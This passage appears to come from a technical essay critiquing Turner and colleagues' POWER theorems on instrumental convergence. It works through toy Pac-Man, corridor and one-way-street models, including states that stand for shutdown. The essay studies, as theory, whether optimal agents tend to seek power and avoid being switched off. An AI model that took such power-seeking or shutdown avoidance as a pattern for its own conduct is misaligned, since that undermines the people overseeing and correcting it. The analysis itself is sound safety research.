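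One way around this is to imagine that the dead agent becomes a "ghost", which keeps observing the world but can no longer affect it. Kosoy considers this fragile. Another way is to list many "dead" states that produce the same observation but have different rewards. This allows for the bodyguard's sacrifice, but the agent can no longer learn those rewards by experiment. It also reopens the dispute about Pac-Man's game-over state, because identical observations can't determine how many dead states to list.

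## Comparing states across all permutations of the rewards

Every remedy so far, including merging states, requires a judgement about which reward distribution to use. Turner and colleagues try to avoid that judgement by comparing two states under a family of distributions and counting how many of the distributions favour each state.

### The orbit of a distribution

The orbit of a reward distribution is the set of all distributions that result from permuting which state gets which reward.

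An earlier example put all the probability on one reward function, which gave 1 to "off" and 0 to the other four states. Its orbit has five members, one for each state that could have the reward of 1. If that reward is at "off", the POWER of "off" is 1 and that of "fork" is 0. If it is at "left" or "right", the POWER of "off" is 0 and that of "fork" is 1. If it is at "start" or "fork", both values are 0, because the agent can't return to either state and POWER leaves out the present reward. POWER is therefore higher at "fork" for two members, higher at "off" for one, and equal for the other two.

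Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote. A state s has at least as much POWER as s′ for "most" distributions if, for every bounded distribution D,

number of members of D's orbit with POWER(s) > POWER(s′) ≥ number with POWER(s) < POWER(s′).

The notation for this is POWER(s) ≥most POWER(s′). "Most" is loose here, since an equal split is enough and ties count for neither side. But the condition is demanding because it has to hold in every orbit.

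### When one state's options contain another's

In the theorems, an agent's options are described by lists that give, for each policy, the expected discounted number of time steps the agent spends in each state. In the small Pac-Man model, "caught" has one such list, with 1 for "caught" and γ/(1 − γ) for "game over". "Alive" has three lists, each with 1 for "alive" and γ/(1 − γ) for one of the survival outcomes. A policy's value is the sum of its entries, each multiplied by that state's reward, so the optimal value is the largest of these sums.

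Let F(s) be the set of lists available from s, and let Fnd(s) contain only those that are strictly better than all the others for some reward function and discount rate. The remaining lists never raise the maximum. F(s) contains a copy of Fnd(s′) if one can swap some states in pairs, leaving the rest alone, so that every list in Fnd(s′) becomes a list in F(s). Proposition 6.6 in the paper then states:

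If F(s) contains a copy of Fnd(s′), then POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ) for every γ from 0 to 1.

"Alive" meets this condition because swapping "caught" with "alive", and "game over" with one survival outcome, turns the only list of "caught" into a list of "alive". The proposition also implies that the reverse relation fails for every γ strictly between 0 and 1 if Fnd(s) contains a list outside the copy. "Alive" has two lists outside the copy, so the reverse relation fails here.

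Proposition 6.12 covers the limit of discount rate 1, where only the long-run share of time spent in each state matters. Let RSD(s) be the set of these long-run shares, one for each policy, and let RSDnd(s) contain those that are strictly best for some reward function:

If RSD(s) contains a copy of RSDnd(s′), then POWER(s, 1) ≥most POWER(s′, 1).

This condition is easier to meet, because the route to the final states no longer has to match.

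### Why the opposing members can't outnumber the rest

Suppose a reward function gives 0.9 to "game over" and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 to the survival outcomes. "Caught" then has a POWER of 0.9 and "alive" has 0.6. If we swap the 0.9 and the 0.2, "alive" has 0.9 and "caught" has 0.2, so the new reward function favours "alive" instead.

The general proof works the same way. Let φ be the set of swaps that puts a copy of the options of s′ among those of s, and let φD be the distribution D after those swaps. If s has less POWER than s′ under D, then

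POWER of s under φD ≥ POWER of s′ under D > POWER of s under D ≥ POWER of s′ under φD.

The first inequality holds because the copy is worth as much under the swapped rewards as the original options are under D, and any further options cannot lower the value. The middle inequality is the assumption. The last inequality is the first applied to φD, because making the same swaps twice restores D.

So φD favours s. The swaps turn different distributions into different distributions, because swapping back recovers the originals. Each member of an orbit that favours s′ is therefore matched with a distinct member of the same orbit that favours s.

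In the Pac-Man model, we can show more than the theorem guarantees. In every orbit, at least three times as many distributions give "alive" more POWER than "caught" as do the reverse. If a distribution gives "caught" more POWER, "game over" must have a higher mean reward than any survival outcome, because the best of the three survival rewards is on average at least as high as each one. Swapping "game over" with any survival outcome then gives a distribution that favours "alive". The three swaps produce different distributions, because each gives the highest mean reward to a different survival outcome.

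For example, if all seven states in the model have different rewards, there are 5,040 permutations. "Alive" has more POWER in 3,780 of them and "caught" has more in the other 1,260, because "game over" has the highest of the four final rewards in a quarter of the permutations.

Turner and colleagues ask whether a model with a million suitable sets of swaps must have a stronger tendency than a model with one, but leave the question open. A follow-up essay gives its answer in its title, *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*.

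The paper also warns that these comparisons hold only for pairs. Suppose three states offer one, two and three final outcomes, with no overlap, and all six outcomes have different rewards. The state with three beats the state with two in 3/5 of the permutations, and the state with two beats the state with one in 2/3. But all three rank in order of their number of outcomes in only 1/3 of the permutations, because the state with three must have the best reward overall (probability 1/2) and the state with two must have the best of the other two states' rewards (probability 2/3).

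### What follows for i.i.d. rewards

Permuting i.i.d. rewards doesn't change their distribution, so its orbit has only one member. If POWER(s) ≥most POWER(s′), s therefore has at least as much POWER as s′ under that distribution. This applies to every bounded i.i.d. distribution wherever the required copy exists. If s also has a strictly useful list outside the copy, Turner and colleagues show that s has strictly more POWER than s′ for continuous i.i.d. rewards at discount rates strictly between 0 and 1. The non-strict inequality also holds for rewards that are correlated but interchangeable, such as those in Tarsney's symmetric distributions.

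State A offers a choice of three terminal states, while state B leads to a coin toss between one fixed terminal state and a choice of twenty. In the long run, each of A's useful policies spends all its time in one state, while each of B's divides its probability equally between two. Swapping states can't turn one pattern into the other, so neither set of options contains a copy of the other, and the theorem does not apply in either direction.

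No stronger theorem of this kind could rank A and B. Each i.i.d. distribution is the only member of its orbit, and A ranks above B under some of these distributions and below B under others.

Delay has a different effect. State C offers an immediate choice of three terminal states, while D leads to an intermediate state with a choice of twenty. Proposition 6.12 ranks D at least as high as C at a discount rate of 1. Below 1, the extra step prevents the lists from matching, and the ranking under i.i.d. rewards depends on the distribution. The POWER of D is the mean reward plus γ times the gain from twenty options, so D overtakes C when γ exceeds the gain from three options divided by the gain from twenty:

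| Reward distribution | D ranks higher when γ is above |
|---|---|
| All-or-nothing, p = 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.55 |
| All-or-nothing, p = 0.5 | 0.75 |
| All-or-nothing, p = 0.99 | 0.9999 |

As p approaches 1, the threshold also approaches 1, so no discount rate below 1 is high enough for every bounded i.i.d. distribution. The essay *From single choice to successive choices* makes a similar point about which actions are optimal, noting that the result for all distributions applies only to average reward per step, which ignores all reward the agent collects before it settles into a loop.

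### Splitting "game over" again

Comparing states across an orbit reduces the dependence on the reward distribution, but the result still depends on the list of states. If "game over" has four versions that the player can choose among, the theorem is still valid but favours "caught" instead of "alive". This is because swapping "caught" with "alive", and three of the versions with the three survival outcomes, puts a copy of the options of "alive" among those of "caught".

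When all the rewards are different, "alive" has more POWER in 3/(3 + k) of the permutations, where k is the number of versions:

| Versions of "game over" | Which options contain a copy of the other's | Share of permutations favouring "alive" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "alive" | 75% |
| 2 | "alive" | 60% |
| 3 | each contains the other's | 50% |
| 4 | "caught" | 43% |
| 10 | "caught" | 23% |

With three versions, the relation holds both ways, so the two states are favoured equally often in every orbit. The same happens with a two-press action log in the five-state example, where "off" and "fork" each lead to two terminal states. Dropping the i.i.d. reward assumption therefore doesn't solve the problem with the log if we still count every permutation equally.

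If chance picks the version of "game over", no policy from "alive" produces the same distribution over final states, so there is no copy. With two or three equally likely versions, "alive" still wins the comparison. Suppose the versions' average reward is higher than the reward of the best survival outcome. If we swap each version's reward with that of a survival outcome, an agent at "alive" can get the highest reward the versions had, while an agent at "caught" gets only an average of rewards the survival outcomes had.

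This argument fails with four equally likely versions. The model has ten states, so a reward function that gives 1 to one state and 0 to the rest has ten distinct permutations. If one of the four versions has the 1, "caught" has a POWER of 1/4 and "alive" has 0. If one of the three survival outcomes has it, "alive" has 1 and "caught" has 0. The two states tie in the remaining three permutations, so "caught" has more POWER in four permutations and "alive" in three. But "alive" has more POWER under i.i.d. uniform rewards, so neither state ranks higher in every orbit.

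Splitting every terminal state into the same number of versions has less effect. If the agent always chooses among the versions, or chance always picks among them with equal probability, the versions can be swapped along with their original states, so the copy is preserved. These splits could still change the size of a lead, or even reverse the order of A and B, under a fixed distribution, but they can't reverse a ranking that Proposition 6.12 supports.

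### Counting every permutation equally

In a footnote, Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they count each member of an orbit once (the counting measure), although some members may be more likely than others in practice. Carried-over rewards show how much these differences in likelihood can matter.

Suppose the four chosen versions of "game over" share one uniform draw, while each of the other six states has its own. "Caught" then has a POWER of 1/2 and "alive" has 3/4, as they did before the split. The orbit contains one distribution for each way of choosing which four of the ten states share a draw, which makes 210. The state whose outcomes have more separate draws ranks higher, so we can count the cases:

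- If at most one version is in the sharing group, "caught" has four separate draws and "alive" has at most three. This covers 95 members, all favouring "caught".
- If two versions are in it, "caught" has three separate draws. "Alive" also has three in 72 members, which are ties, and two in the other 18, which favour "caught".
- If three or four versions are in it, "caught" has at most two separate draws and "alive" has three. This covers 25 members, all favouring "alive".

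"Caught" therefore ranks higher under 113 of the permuted distributions and "alive" under 25, even though "alive" ranks higher under the original. In one of the 113, the rewards for the four directions Pac-Man might face when he dies vary separately, but all three survival outcomes get the same reward. Few people would consider that distribution as plausible as the original.

We could weight the members by how plausible they are. If the original has weight w and the other 209 share the rest equally, the total weight favouring "alive" is w + (1 − w) × 24/209, and the total favouring "caught" is (1 − w) × 113/209. The first total is larger when w is above about 0.30. But choosing these weights amounts to choosing a reward distribution, which the comparison was supposed to make unnecessary.

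The paper defends the equal count for cases where we have no prior information about the reward function, while noting that designers usually try to specify a good one. The equal count seems reasonable for a neutral comparison over a given list of states. But this defense doesn't justify the choice of list, and the equal count discards the information in carried-over rewards about which states are alike.

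Turner and Tadepalli (2022) do not assume that decision-makers are optimal. They find that many decision rules are "retargetable" and prove that retargetability is enough to produce a tendency to seek power. But relaxing the assumption of optimality doesn't settle which permutations are likely.

### Random ghosts

Turner and colleagues describe the symmetries needed for Proposition 6.6 as "hard-to-satisfy". They expect Proposition 6.12 to apply much more widely, because many environments used in reinforcement learning have repeated structure, such as several similar rooms. ofer doubted that this would help when the environment is random.

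His example was Pac-Man with at least one ghost that always moves at random. If the player dies immediately, the game stays in one particular terminal state forever. If the player survives, no policy can guarantee any particular terminal state, because the final screen also shows where the ghosts are. No long-run list after surviving puts all its weight on one state, so none can match the list for dying. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to this version of the game, though ofer noted that the ghosts in the original apparently move at random only when they are "frightened". Turner and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that irregular randomness can make the similarity requirement hard to satisfy, and they leave sets of options that are "almost similar" to future work.

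Adding a little randomness to the three-outcome model shows why that work may be difficult. Suppose the outcome chosen from "alive" occurs with probability 0.99, and each of the other two with probability 0.005. Under i.i.d. uniform rewards, the POWER of "alive" is then 0.985 times the average best reward plus 0.005 times the average sum of the three rewards, or 0.985 × 0.75 + 0.005 × 1.5 = 0.746. This is barely below its value of 0.75 without the randomness, and the POWER of "caught" is still 0.5.

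Adding the randomness can reverse the count over permutations. Consider a reward function that gives 0 to one of the seven states and 1 to the rest. Without the randomness, "alive" has more POWER than "caught" when "game over" has the 0, and the two tie in the other six permutations. With the randomness, "caught" has more POWER in the three permutations where a survival outcome has the 0, because "alive" then has a POWER of 0.995 instead of 1. Each permutation counts equally, so "caught" now wins by three to one, even though it leads by only 0.005 in each of those three and "alive" leads by 1 when "game over" has the 0.

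### Streets and corridors

ofer's earlier objection about loops applies to another of his examples, a car on a one-way street. The car can stay where it is or move forward, and the last position is equivalent to being shut down. With five positions, i.i.d. uniform rewards and a discount rate close to 1, the first position has a POWER of about 5/6 and the second has about 4/5. Yet moving forward from the first position is optimal for about four-fifths of reward functions, because the best of the five positions is usually further on.

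This doesn't contradict Proposition 6.12, which correctly ranks the first position above the second. It is a problem for the paper's further theorems, which predict what optimal agents do. Those theorems need extra conditions that separate the futures following different actions, but staying put leaves every later position available. Turner replied that an optimal car still tends to end up before the last position, which is true for about four-fifths of reward functions.

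Loops also limit what we can conclude about POWER from the propositions. Suppose an agent in a corridor of three cells can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring cell. From the middle cell, it can reach the best cell in one step, so its POWER under i.i.d. uniform rewards is 3/4 at every discount rate. From an end cell, it may need two steps. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards of its own cell, the middle cell and the far end, its POWER at a discount rate of 1/2 is the expected maximum of r₁, r₂ and (r₂ + r₃)/2, which is about 0.698.

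Proposition 6.6 does not establish even this ranking. One useful policy from the end cell passes through the middle and stops at the far end. No policy from the middle cell passes through a second cell and stops in a third, so the middle cell's options do not contain a copy of the end cell's options. Proposition 6.12 does apply, but at a discount rate of 1 each cell can reach the same final states, so the middle cell no longer has an advantage.
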